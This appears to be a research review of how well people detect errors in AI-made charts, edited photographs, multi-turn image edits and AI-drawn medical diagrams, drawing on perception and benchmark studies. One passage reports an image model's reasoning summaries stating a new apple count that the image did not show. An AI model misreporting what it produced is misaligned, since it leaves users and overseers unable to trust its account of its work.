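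*Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests* (Pandey and Ottley, 2025) reports that people answered an average of 39% of the trick items correctly, or about 6 of 15. Individual scores ranged from 0% to 93%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The average is low, since random guessing would get a third of the items right if they all had three options like the GDP question. The wide range means the choice of reviewer matters a lot. Developers could screen reviewers with the shorter version from *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (Cui, Ge and colleagues), which has 11 trick items and 4 normal ones and picks each question based on previous answers.

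Some of the failures may come from trouble reading charts in general. Pandey and Ottley report that people averaged 28.8, after a correction for guessing, on VLAT, an older test with 53 questions about well-made charts. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that newer AI models do better than people on a version of that test but still struggle to recognize misleading charts.

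Biselli and colleagues report that people taking CALVI, especially those with weaker chart-reading skills, had the most trouble with manipulated scales, missing data and overplotting (so many marks that they hide each other). Missing data is a particular concern because missing or extra data was also Nano Banana Pro's most common failure on infographics. A CALVI item has to leave some visible sign of the omission, such as a gap in the years, but an assistant that drops one of ten countries from a bar chart may leave none.

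Ge and colleagues excluded from CALVI faults that people can't detect by eye and those that take subject knowledge to recognize. CALVI therefore covers only errors that a reviewer could catch from the picture alone, not wrong values that match their labels. They also excluded one misleader that involves area, because many types of chart don't use area to show values.

CALVI measures whether people reach the right conclusion, so even for the faults it covers, it doesn't show how often people notice them. Someone might notice the odd axis in the GDP chart and still get the subtraction wrong. The question also directs attention to the two periods where the uneven scale matters. Reviewers get no such hint, so they would probably find fewer faults. On the other hand, they might find more because they are looking for faults rather than trying to answer a question.

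### Finding a planted error

Very few experiments have planted a wrong value in a chart and asked people to find it. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues avoided wrong values in their study because, when values or labels change, readers need the original table or other evidence, and the task becomes fact-checking. Reviewers of AI-made charts have to do that fact-checking, but no published experiment seems to have given people AI-made charts with the source data and counted both hits and false alarms.

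The *VizLinter* study came closer than most to testing this kind of review, since it asked people to find and fix errors in a set of charts. The errors were violations of design rules. One was using the size of a mark to show negative numbers, which only some participants recognized as a mistake. Participants took an average of 97.7 seconds per chart and still missed some errors. At that pace, 1,000 charts would take about 27 hours, including time for corrections. Some errors were visible only in the code that produced the chart, and participants sometimes overlooked those.

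Reviewers can also miss something large if they are busy with another task. *Jurassic Mark* (2021) put the shape of a dinosaur in a plot. When participants had to focus on some of the data and ignore the rest, 93.3% missed the dinosaur in one second and 61.1% missed it in 2.5 seconds. Among people without that task, 5 of 20 missed it in one second and 2 of 19 missed it in 2.5 seconds.

The groups were small, and a reviewer normally has much longer than 2.5 seconds. Still, the difference suggests that a reviewer who uses a checklist to go through the title, legend and colours one by one may miss an odd pattern in the data. Looking over the whole chart first might help, though the experiment didn't test that.

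The nearest evidence on wrong values comes from spreadsheets. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people looked for errors that others had made naturally and found 54 of 97 (56%). They had difficulty with planning errors, where the author had the wrong calculation in mind before typing anything. Calculating a growth rate from the wrong base year is a planning error.

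*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) used 42 planted errors. People who worked in industry corrected 72% of them and students 58%, but the gap varied with the type of error.

| Type of planted error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
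| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Clerical or immaterial | 4 | 17% | 11% |

The professionals' advantage was 16 points for formula errors but only 5 for data-entry errors, which are the closest match to an assistant copying 780 million from the wrong column instead of 870 million. Experience may help reviewers more with bad formulas than with plausible wrong numbers, although eight planted errors are too few to be sure.

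These results apply best to charts that come with their code and data table, because reviewers can then check numbers and formulas much as they would in a spreadsheet. If reviewers caught 56% to 72% of the errors, they would miss 14 to 22 of the 50 faulty charts in the earlier example of 1,000.

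## Experiments on noticing edits in photographs

Reviewers can check spreadsheets and charts by comparing numbers, but an edited photograph usually has none to compare, so they have to notice that something in the scene is wrong. Psychologists have shown since the 1990s that people often miss large, clearly visible things in pictures, and the reasons also apply to AI edits.

### Changes between two pictures

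People can fail to see a large difference between two versions of a scene, which psychologists call change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, measured it with a flickering display. A photograph appeared twice, for about a quarter of a second each time, then an altered version appeared twice, and the cycle repeated for up to a minute. A blank grey screen appeared for 80 milliseconds between pictures. Ten people watched for the change, pressed a key when they saw it, and described it. The changes were large: an object disappeared, switched between blue and red, or moved.

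Five other people had described each scene beforehand. Viewers took an average of 4.7 seconds to find a change to something that at least three of the five had mentioned. They took 10.9 seconds to find a change to something nobody had mentioned, although these changes were on average more than 20% larger. In some photographs, viewers needed more than 50 seconds.

Without the blank screens, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds. A sudden change normally looks like movement, which draws the eye, but the blank screens made the whole picture flicker and hid that movement. People then had to search the scene part by part. They found the change much faster if they first read a word naming the object that changed, so the objects themselves were easy to see.

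A reviewer who has both the original and the edited photograph can line them up and switch between them instantly, which should make a changed object seem to jump. The change is much harder to notice if the screen goes blank while the second image loads.

### Things nobody is looking for

People can also miss something in a single picture because they are paying attention to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit.

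In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to scroll through CT scans of lungs and look for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 (83%) didn't report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

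Half of the radiologists looked at the gorilla and still missed it, which is called a look-but-fail-to-see error. Overall, 83% missed it, whether or not their eyes landed on it. Later papers sometimes misreport this figure as the share who looked at it.

Expertise gives only partial protection. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices who did the same task noticed the gorilla. It also cites a finding that skilled basketball players notice the gorilla in the video more often than beginners do. But expertise can also increase inattentional blindness, according to the paper's subtitle.

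*Inattentional blindness in medicine* also reviews studies in which the unexpected object mattered to the patient, such as a large breast mass, unlike the gorilla, which a radiologist could reasonably ignore. It also notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to notice others. This is a concern for AI-made pictures because their errors cluster. A reviewer who has just found a misspelled title may be less likely to notice the wrong bar below it.

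Reviewers of edited photographs also tend to look for something specific. Someone who asked an assistant to remove a lamp post will check that it is gone, but may not notice that the name on the shop sign behind it has changed.

### Errors that are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants search displays somewhat like baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

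Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them had only one chance to answer. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays had one and 31% when only 2% did, while their false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. On those averages, d′ is about 3.7 in both conditions and c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4, which means people were just as good at telling the displays apart but more reluctant to report a tool.

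The other ten people could press a key to change their previous answer. They missed 4% of tools when tools were common and 10% when they were rare, a difference that could be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered "absent" too quickly. They doubted that this happens in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with under 3 seconds per display in their experiment. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later research has found that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

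*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people consistently needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in this threshold, so the average shift may be an overestimate. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI-made pictures seldom get such prompt feedback, so their threshold might shift slightly less.

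Most of the experiments Caruso and colleagues included set the rare condition at 2% to 5%, which covers the 5% rate of faulty charts in the earlier example. If rarity raised that reviewer's c from 0.38 to 1.0, they would catch 23 faulty charts instead of 35.

Boredom may be part of the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. They attributed most of the extra misses when Ts were rare to mind wandering. If so, shorter sessions might help, though the experiment didn't test that.

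Some kinds of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often finds misspelled labels could similarly miss a rare reversed arrow.

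### Photographs that people edited by hand

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, provide a baseline from before generative AI. Nightingale altered photographs with ordinary editing software in five ways:

- airbrushing a face, for example by removing wrinkles or sweat
- adding or removing an object
- distorting the geometry, such as the angle of a building
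- making a shadow inconsistent with the rest of the scene
- combining all four

In the first experiment, 707 people each looked at ten photographs from the web, five of them altered. Nobody saw two versions of the same scene, and there was no time limit. People flagged 60% of the altered photographs and 28% of the originals, for a d′ (a measure of sensitivity) of 0.80. If 50 of 1,000 photographs had been altered, people flagging at those rates would flag 30 correctly and 266 falsely.

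People who flagged a photograph as altered then saw it again under a grid of nine boxes and tried to choose the box containing the alteration. They chose correctly 45% of the time, compared with 24% for random guessing. So people often suspected a photograph without knowing what was wrong with it.

The second experiment used new photographs and 659 new people, who had to choose a box (now out of 12) for every photograph, including those they thought were genuine. The hit rate rose slightly to 65%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 42% and d′ fell to 0.56. Having to look for an alteration in every photograph may have made people more suspicious without making them more accurate, but the new photographs could also explain some of the difference.

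This time people picked the right box for 56% of the altered photographs, compared with a chance rate of 23%, based on how often people chose the same boxes in the unaltered versions. They both flagged and located a little under half of the alterations. For another 10% of the altered photographs, they chose the right box but called the photograph genuine, and for 18% they flagged the photograph but chose the wrong box.

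Nightingale and colleagues expected physically impossible alterations, such as a shadow on the wrong side of a face, to be easier to detect than possible ones. They were in the first experiment, but in the second people were best at detecting added or removed objects. The amount of change to the pixels was a better predictor in the second experiment, where it correlated at 0.80 with the share of people who flagged each photograph. People apparently don't check shadows and angles very closely. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven later experiments in which people noticed larger errors more often but still detected them poorly.

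### Photographs edited with AI

Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, tested 42 people on 1,000 images from a dataset called SAGI. Half of the images were unaltered, and in the rest AI had replaced or removed something. Participants said whether each image contained an edit and drew a box around any region they suspected. The paper reports that they judged 69% of the images correctly, though its results table gives 67%.

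Participants were much worse at finding the edit. Their score was intersection over union, the area shared by the participant's box and the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.15, about the score of two equal-sized boxes that share a quarter of their area. The measure is strict, since a box in the right place but twice as wide and twice as tall as the correct one scores only 0.25.

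Giakoumoglou and colleagues had used the vision-language model GPT-4o to sort the edits by how convincing they were. GPT-4o first judged whether an edited image looked realistic. If it did, they showed the model the edited image and the original together, once in each order, and asked it to pick the authentic one. They labelled an edit "deceiving" if GPT-4o picked the edited image at least once, or said both times that both images were authentic. People detected 35% of the deceiving edits and 74% of those that GPT-4o had found easiest. These figures suggest that people flagged about half of all the edited images and 10% to 20% of the unaltered ones.

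People may detect some edits by noticing changes outside the edited region. Many AI editors compress the whole photograph and then rebuild it, which slightly alters even the parts the user wanted to keep. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested whether these changes affect people's judgments by restoring the original pixels outside the edited region. Their 153 participants correctly identified 71.6% of real photographs and 63.8% of ordinary edits, but only 56.2% of edits with the original pixels restored, even though the AI-made content was identical in both versions.

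The pasting that OpenAI recommends for protecting the rest of an image therefore also removes a clue that an edit took place.

### Looking at an edit without noticing it

*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) examines whether people miss AI edits because they never look at them or because they look and see nothing wrong. The 59 participants judged photographs online while a webcam tracked their eyes. Each of the 60 scenes had an unaltered version and four edited ones, which differed in the size of the edit and in whether the new object made sense in the scene. Each participant saw only one version of a scene.

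In one photograph of a dog and a bed, for example, the small edit replaced the dog with a cat or a toaster, and the large edit replaced the bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. Small edits covered 5% to 10% of the picture, and large ones covered 25% to 40%. Deng restored the original pixels outside the edit and used GPT-4o to screen out badly drawn edits, so that people wouldn't notice an edit just because it looked blurry.

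Participants saw edited photographs in 1,704 trials. They looked at the edited region in 1,381 of these trials (81%) and correctly judged the photograph to be edited in 841 (49%). Since they failed to look at the region in only 323 trials, they must have looked at it in at least 540 of the 863 trials where they missed the edit, so at least 63% of the misses were look-but-fail-to-see errors.

The size of the edit mainly affected where people looked. They spent 60% of their viewing time on large edits and 16% on small ones, though small edits got more attention relative to their area. Whether the object made sense had no detectable effect on this measure of attention, but the odds of a correct judgement roughly doubled when the object was out of place. Size had a much weaker effect on judgement, which was not statistically significant after Deng's correction for multiple tests.

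This seems to conflict with Nightingale and colleagues' finding that the amount of physical change mattered more than plausibility. But Nightingale's implausible photographs broke the laws of optics or perspective, while Deng's contained objects that didn't belong. Most people can tell that a toaster is out of place where a dog should be, even if they can't work out where its shadow should fall.

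Deng's results need more support before anyone relies on the details. They come from a single preprint, and webcam eye tracking is less precise than laboratory equipment. Some looks recorded as landing on a small edit may have landed beside it, and people would often look at a large edit by chance. The statistical model accounted for some participants being better than others, but not for differences between photographs or in how people responded to the same kind of edit. Leaving these out can make results look more certain than they are, although accounting for differences between photographs barely changed the effects of edit size on judgement. The paper also repeats the mistaken claim that 83% of the radiologists looked at the gorilla.

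The 49% is a hit rate, and Deng's analysis excludes the unaltered photographs, so there is no false-alarm rate. The comparison between a cat and a toaster is more reliable. The same people judged both kinds of edit, mixed together, so a difference in their general readiness to say "edited" can't explain why they caught more toasters.

### Why the scores differ

The table puts the main results side by side.

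| Experiment | Unaltered photographs flagged | Edited photographs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, web photographs | 28% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Nightingale and colleagues, new photographs | 42% | 65% | 0.56 |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues (estimated from their scores) | 10–20% | about 50% | about 1 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, ordinary AI edits | 28% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues, original pixels restored | 28% | 56% | 0.73 |
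| Deng | not reported | 49% | unknown |

People were no worse at noticing AI edits than older manual ones, but the experiments used different photographs, so this doesn't show that AI edits are as easy to detect. The AI editing models were also fairly old. Nebioglu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two other open models, and Deng used FLUX.1 Fill. None of these experiments tested the image models that ChatGPT and Gemini offer now.

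Whether people notice an edit can depend heavily on which AI method made it. In the user study for *CannyEdit* (2025), an AI editing method, 137 people saw pairs of images and picked the one that AI had edited. When the other image was a real photograph, general users picked CannyEdit's image 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, and people with experience of AI images picked it 42% of the time. For other editing methods, the rates ran from 76% to 89%. The developers were testing their own method, but they excluded people who did badly in a screening test, which should have made detection more likely.

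Results also depend on which edits researchers include. The gap between 35% and 74% in the SAGI experiment came from sorting edits within one dataset, so a researcher who tested only the convincing ones would have reported that people are very poor at spotting edits. Convincing edits are fairly common. Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, asked 1,829 online workers about 4,950 images, 4,500 of them AI-edited. The workers could see which region to examine. Of the 3,412 images that received a quality label, 56% contained an object that most raters found realistic.

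People in all these experiments knew they were looking for edits, which probably raised their hit rates above what they would manage when reading the news. It is unclear how much this helps. In the first experiment by Nightingale and colleagues, people who believed that more than 70% of the photographs they see in everyday life are manipulated had a slightly higher d′, but the second experiment didn't clearly confirm this.

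The effect of viewing time is similarly uncertain. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people judged whether portraits were real or entirely AI-made. They were right only 54% of the time, and needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance. Nightingale and colleagues instead found that quicker answers were more often correct, but their participants chose how long to look, typically 24 to 30 seconds, so the quick answers may have come from the easy photographs. Neither result shows that making reviewers look longer would improve their reviews.

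### From spotting edits to checking facts

All these scores measure how well participants judge whether a photograph is authentic. Suppose someone asks an assistant to brighten a street photograph, and the edit also changes a speed-limit sign from 30 to 50. A participant could notice odd lighting and correctly answer "edited" without noticing the sign.

The location results are closer to fact-checking, because people had to say where the change was. Even these results may overstate how well reviewers would spot a false number on a cleanly drawn sign. People in the experiments could find an edit from a smudge or an odd texture, but a well-drawn 50 looks as genuine as a 30. Only a reviewer who knows the street or has the original photograph could tell that it's wrong.

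The original makes the error possible to find, but the reviewer could still miss it because of change blindness, particularly when comparing pictures over several rounds of editing. Nightingale and colleagues cite research in which people missed changes even when the two pictures were side by side. A road sign in the background is also the sort of detail that viewers in the flicker experiment took longest to find. Giving the reviewer a list of the things that must stay the same could help, much as naming the changed object helped viewers in that experiment.

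Deng's finding about plausible objects probably also applies to factual errors, although nobody in that experiment had to check a fact. Replacing 8.7 with 7.8 is much like replacing a dog with a cat, since both replacements fit their surroundings and give a reader no reason to stop. A record that a reviewer opened an image, or even looked at the right part of it, is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked it.

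The effect of rarity should carry over more directly, because it doesn't depend on judging authenticity. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift did not differ reliably between medical images, simulated baggage, everyday objects and letters, or between professionals and novices. Reviewers who rarely find a faulty chart will probably also become more reluctant to flag one. The experiments on edited photographs don't measure this effect, because about half of their pictures were edited.

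## Unrequested changes over several rounds of image editing

In July 2025 the police department in Westbrook, Maine, apologized for posting an altered photograph of drug evidence. An officer had used ChatGPT to add a patch to the picture, and the edit also changed the packaging and hid or removed some items, according to the Sun Journal. Nobody in the department noticed these changes. When the public raised concerns, department leaders assumed the real packages had gibberish printed on them, but the original text was in English. The Bangor Daily News (2025) reports that the department will stop posting evidence pictures.

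The department missed these changes after a single edit, although it had the original. People often edit a picture several times, and OpenAI's image tools support multi-turn editing. Each round can introduce more unrequested changes, and these can build up.

### Why one edit can change the rest of the picture

The area outside a user's mask can change because many image models draw a whole new picture, using the old one as a guide. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, explains that the model redraws that area as close to the original as it can.

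Each new edit starts from the previous edit's output, including any flaws. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) explains why the flaws accumulate. Developers usually train editing models on clean pictures, so the models are less reliable on their own slightly damaged output. A model that has learned to keep whatever the user didn't mention may also keep the damage.

In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the edits themselves by asking Nano Banana Pro for an exact copy of a picture 100 times in a row, each time using its previous output. The damage was obvious after about 5 to 10 rounds, but some details disappeared sooner. In a grid of cartoon faces with four different eye colours, the model began reducing the colours to red and blue in the second round.

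The model's summaries of its reasoning were a poor guide to the images it produced. In another test, the model had to add one apple to a table in each round. In one run, the image stayed at seven apples for three rounds, while the summary gave the new total as eight. In the replica test, visible noise first came up in the summaries after 20 to 37 rounds on average, depending on the picture.

An image's contents can also change without its quality visibly declining. Dorfman and colleagues ran 40 edits that repeatedly switched between a dog and a cat and between a living room and a beach. The images still looked good at the end because no detail had to be preserved for long, but the living room had a different layout when it came back.

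### How benchmarks measure unrequested changes

*EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates unrequested changes from requested ones by tracking the objects in each photograph. Software first lists the objects, then writes three editing instructions, such as removing a door or changing the colour of a pole. After each instruction, it updates a list of the objects that should still look as they did at the start. The benchmark has 572 photographs and 1,716 instructions.

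It checks whether a model followed an instruction by comparing the new image with the previous one. For consistency, it compares the new image with the original:

consistency = ½ × (background similarity + average similarity of the unedited objects)

The background is everything outside the boxes around objects that have appeared at any point. A neural network called DINOv3 converts each region into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its appearance. Two regions are similar if their features are similar. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing pixels because an object that moves slightly can differ at almost every pixel and still look the same.

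Dorfman and colleagues extended the test to ten edits, with 252 series on real photographs. Each series includes one or two "anchor" objects that no instruction may mention. The test has three measures of unrequested change:

- **Consistency score.** A vision-language model sees the original, the final image and all ten instructions, and rates from 1 to 5 how well everything else has survived. A 5 means that nothing else changed, and a 1 means that most of the scene did.
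- **Anchor distance.** This is one minus the similarity between an anchor's features in the original and in the final image, so zero means no measured difference.
- **Background distance.** Another network compares the background patch by patch, in a way meant to match how different two pictures look to people. New objects that the user requested can raise this distance too.

These measures detect general damage better than they detect a wrong fact. One changed digit on a sign would probably barely change the features of a whole background. Chen and colleagues also warn that vision-language models often miss small local changes, which weakens any consistency score that relies on such a model.

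### How far the scores fall

In the three-edit test, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 94.5 out of 100 for consistency after one edit, 91.2 after two and 88.5 after three. Its predecessor, GPT-Image-1, fell from 81.0 after one edit to 75.5 after three, so newer models can be much more consistent. But a model can also score well by changing little. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev had the highest consistency after three edits, at 90.2, but carried out all three instructions in only 17% of series, compared with 40% for GPT-Image-1.5.

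*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models on 100 series of eight edits. A vision-language model compared each result with the original image and all the instructions so far, and rated the result's consistency from 0 to 10.

| Model | After 1 edit | After 4 edits | After 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 9.06 | 7.51 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.58 | 8.53 | 6.80 |
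| GPT-Image-2 | 8.72 | 7.82 | 5.81 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.60 | 7.69 | 4.52 |

The later scores make a typical picture look worse than it was, because once a model scored below 6 on consistency or on following instructions, the benchmark gave it zero for the rest of that series. GPT-Image-2's 5.81 is an average of fairly good pictures and many zeros. At least 59 of its 100 series must have got through the first seven edits without failing, since no picture can score more than 10.

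After ten edits in the *ACEdit* test, the open model FLUX.2-klein-9B had an average consistency score of 3.03 out of 5. Training it further on its own outputs raised this to 3.85 and reduced the anchor distance from 0.31 to 0.20. An undistilled version of the same model, which takes more steps to generate an image, scored only 1.08, so most of the scene had changed in nearly every series. Dorfman and colleagues did not test the commercial models, and neither they nor the *MTEdit* team tested GPT-Image-2.5 or 2.6.

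The choice of judge can change the scores a lot. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) reports that its model successfully completed all ten edits in 38% of sessions, with GPT-4o as the judge. When Dorfman and colleagues scored the same model with Gemma-4-31B as the judge, the figure was 10%. The decline over successive edits appears in every benchmark, but the exact scores are much less certain.

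### Why small steps can escape notice

Suppose an infographic has a bar 200 pixels tall, and each edit makes it 2% taller without changing its printed value. Suppose also that people notice height differences only of 5% or more. After *n* edits, the bar is 200 × 1.02ⁿ pixels tall.

| Edits | Height in pixels | Difference from the last version | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 2% | 2% |
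| 2 | 208 | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 212 | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 221 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 244 | 2% | 22% |

A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it never sees a difference large enough to notice, and approves a bar that ends up 22% too tall. They would notice the error at the third edit if they compared each version with the original.

The example assumes that every edit changes the bar in the same direction. If each edit were equally likely to make the bar 2% taller or 2% shorter, many of the changes would cancel out, and the bar would be more than 5% off after ten edits about a third of the time. Real drift could follow either pattern. Colour shifts seem to build up in one direction, since Tang and colleagues saw a green tint grow over repeated copies.

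*MT Forcing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that small movements between rounds can be misleading. The researchers matched points in each new image to the previous one and measured how far they had moved. At the seventh edit, the points moved by an average of 0.72 pixels for one model and 0.76 for another, but the first model scored 1.96 out of 10 for consistency with the original and the instructions, while the second scored 8.19. Zeros for earlier failures explain some of this gap, and the pixel measure ignores colour and wording. Still, a reviewer could not have told the two models apart by how far the points moved in the latest round.

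Some changes happen all at once. If the fourth edit turns an 8.7 into a 7.8, a reviewer who compares each version with the previous one has one chance to notice, because from the fifth edit on both versions show 7.8. A reviewer who compares each version with the original, which still shows 8.7, has another chance after every edit.

### Comparing with the original after many edits

The original image becomes harder to use for comparison as requested changes accumulate. In the ten-edit test, typically 57% of the picture lay outside the boxes around the edited objects. In the rest, a reviewer would have to work out which differences the user had requested. Some requests, such as turning the whole photograph into a watercolour, should change every part of the picture, which leaves nothing to compare directly.

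A reviewer also can't tell from the original alone whether a later edit has undone an earlier one. Dorfman and colleagues gave their model the original photograph along with the latest version. Consistency rose from 3.85 to 4.08, but the score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80. A stool that the user had turned yellow went back to blue, and a green ball went back to red. In another series, an edit to make a hiker smile also removed the sunglasses added by an earlier edit. A reviewer who compared the result only with the original would see no sunglasses in either image and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

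So the reviewer needs the original image and the full list of instructions, as the judges in these benchmarks have. The best comparison for a deliberately changed part is the version in which the reviewer approved the change.

Users can avoid accumulated damage by combining all their instructions and applying them to the original in one edit. In the three-edit test, Qwen-Image-Edit followed instructions better this way, but Nano Banana followed them better one at a time. Starting again from the original can also change details that the user has already approved. *MT Forcing* shows a teapot whose floral pattern kept changing with each new instruction, when the full list was applied to the original each time.

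### Labels, tables and charts

In an evidence photograph, everything outside the new patch should stay identical, so the department could have pasted the patch onto the original and left the packages untouched. Pasting is harder with an infographic, because adding an item may require everything else to move. *InfoEdit* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 infographics, therefore lets elements move but requires everything the user didn't mention to remain present. A reviewer can't find errors just by looking for elements that moved, because many of those moves are legitimate.

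Moving an element can change a picture's meaning. Suppose a map has two towns 40 pixels apart, and each edit moves one town's label 4 pixels towards the other town. After ten edits, the label sits beside the wrong town. Every word on the map is still spelled correctly, so a reviewer who checks only the text would find no error.

Changing one fact can also require changes to others. If a user corrects one figure in a table, the total should change but the neighbouring figures should not. *Pixels or Code?* (2026) gives separate scores for requested edits, dependent updates and preservation of the rest. *Charts Are Not Images* (2025) found that chart edits involving numbers were often the hardest. A model might add a bar at the wrong value, shift the scale of the axis, or fail to update the legend.

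In one example from *InfoVis* (2026), a user asked the paper's slide-editing model to replace two line graphs with scatter plots. The model drew four plots and deleted the table beside them. In another example, the model had to put an existing chart on a slide, but it redrew the chart with wrong legend entries and axis labels. The new chart still looked broadly like the one the user had supplied.

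*ChartSync* (2026) scores an edited chart separately on its text, its untouched areas and whether its shapes match the new data. It can do this because it has a correct version of each edited chart, which an office reviewer normally won't have. The eight- and ten-edit tests use ordinary scenes instead of charts or tables, so they don't show how often unrequested changes appear in a figure over a long series of edits.

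### Can people find these changes?

*EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) is the closest human study. Three paid annotators who had passed a qualification test viewed each of 783 AI-edited photographs beside the original. They judged whether the edit followed the instruction, looked for unintended distortions, and corrected and added to a computer-written description of the differences.

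Annotators found an average of six differences per edit, although the user had normally asked for only one. By majority vote, 38% of the edits had significant distortions and another 57% had mild ones. All three annotators gave the same answer for only 42% to 57% of edits, depending on the question. People asked to compare an edit with the original can therefore find many unrequested changes, but one reviewer may miss or excuse what another reports. We don't know what share of the changes the annotators caught, because nobody had an independent list of them all. The study also covered only single edits.

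Other studies asked people different questions. In *What Changed?* (2025), people rated how well 1,000 edited images preserved the background, but these ratings don't show whether they found a particular change. The 4,576 human judgements in *EdiVal-Agent* covered only whether the model had followed the instruction. Deng and Nebioglu and colleagues showed people one image at a time, without the original. Tang and colleagues did not ask people to rate single rounds of copying, because they thought the damage from one round was too small to judge precisely.

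No published experiment seems to have planted unrequested factual changes in a long series of edits and counted how many of them reviewers found and how many false alarms they raised. None seems to have tested whether reviewers find more errors by comparing the latest image with the original than with the previous version. Gradual changes add up, so they should be easier to see against the original, but change blindness could still make people miss a wrong label with both pictures in front of them. The 5% threshold in the bar example is an assumption, and researchers would need to measure it separately for heights, positions, colours and text.

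## Expert and novice ratings of AI-drawn diagrams

An AI-drawn diagram of the heart usually has no original to compare it with, so a reviewer must rely on their own knowledge of the heart. Most of the evidence on how well people judge AI-drawn diagrams comes from medicine, where researchers have asked surgeons, nurses and students to rate them.

### Ratings of older image models

In *Art or Artifact*, Temsah, Alhuzaimi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in late 2023 to generate 110 labelled illustrations for medical students: ten of a normal heart and five of each of 20 congenital heart defects. Thirty-three health professionals and students rated every image for anatomical accuracy, usefulness of labels, attractiveness and suitability for teaching. They judged accuracy using set criteria and a correct reference image, rating each image as accurate, midway or fabricated.

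Of the 3,630 ratings, 80.8% were "fabricated" and 2.5% were "accurate". These percentages are shares of ratings, not of images. The share of "fabricated" ratings was lower for normal hearts, at 47.9%. The images showed blood vessels that don't exist and often lacked valves.

*Assessment of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Creating Medical Illustrations* (Moin, Nasir and colleagues, 2024) compared AI images of four kinds of corneal transplant with drawings by a member of the research team. Four reviewers marked the drawings and 12 AI images. The human drawings got 97% of the available marks, DALL-E 3 got 29%, and a version of ChatGPT customized for medical illustration got 38%. Every AI image showed extra irises or an extra eye inside the eye. A similar study of laser eye surgery had almost the same results (96%, 33% and 39%), according to a review by Wang, Song and colleagues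 (2026), *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*.

The largest of these studies, *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* (Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), covered five hand conditions and six image generators. A hand surgery fellow, a resident and a medical student scored 1,500 images from 0 to 2 on five criteria. DALL-E was the most accurate generator, but averaged only 0.80 for anatomy, where a 1 means the important structures are present but in the wrong place. It scored the full 2.00 for detail and clarity. Some made-up anatomy appeared in 99.8% of the images. Duggan and colleagues compared the scores with a human-made control, but assumed the control deserved full marks instead of having the reviewers score it.

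### Ratings of newer models

Image models have improved since then, but few studies have rated the newer models' medical diagrams. Wang and colleagues found 15 studies that directly evaluated AI-made anatomical images, and only two were from 2026. In one of those, a radiologist and two anatomists rated 12 images from four tools. Gemini did best on complex shapes, but accuracy still fell as the structures became more complicated. No ratings of medical diagrams from GPT-Image-2 or its successors seem to have been published yet.

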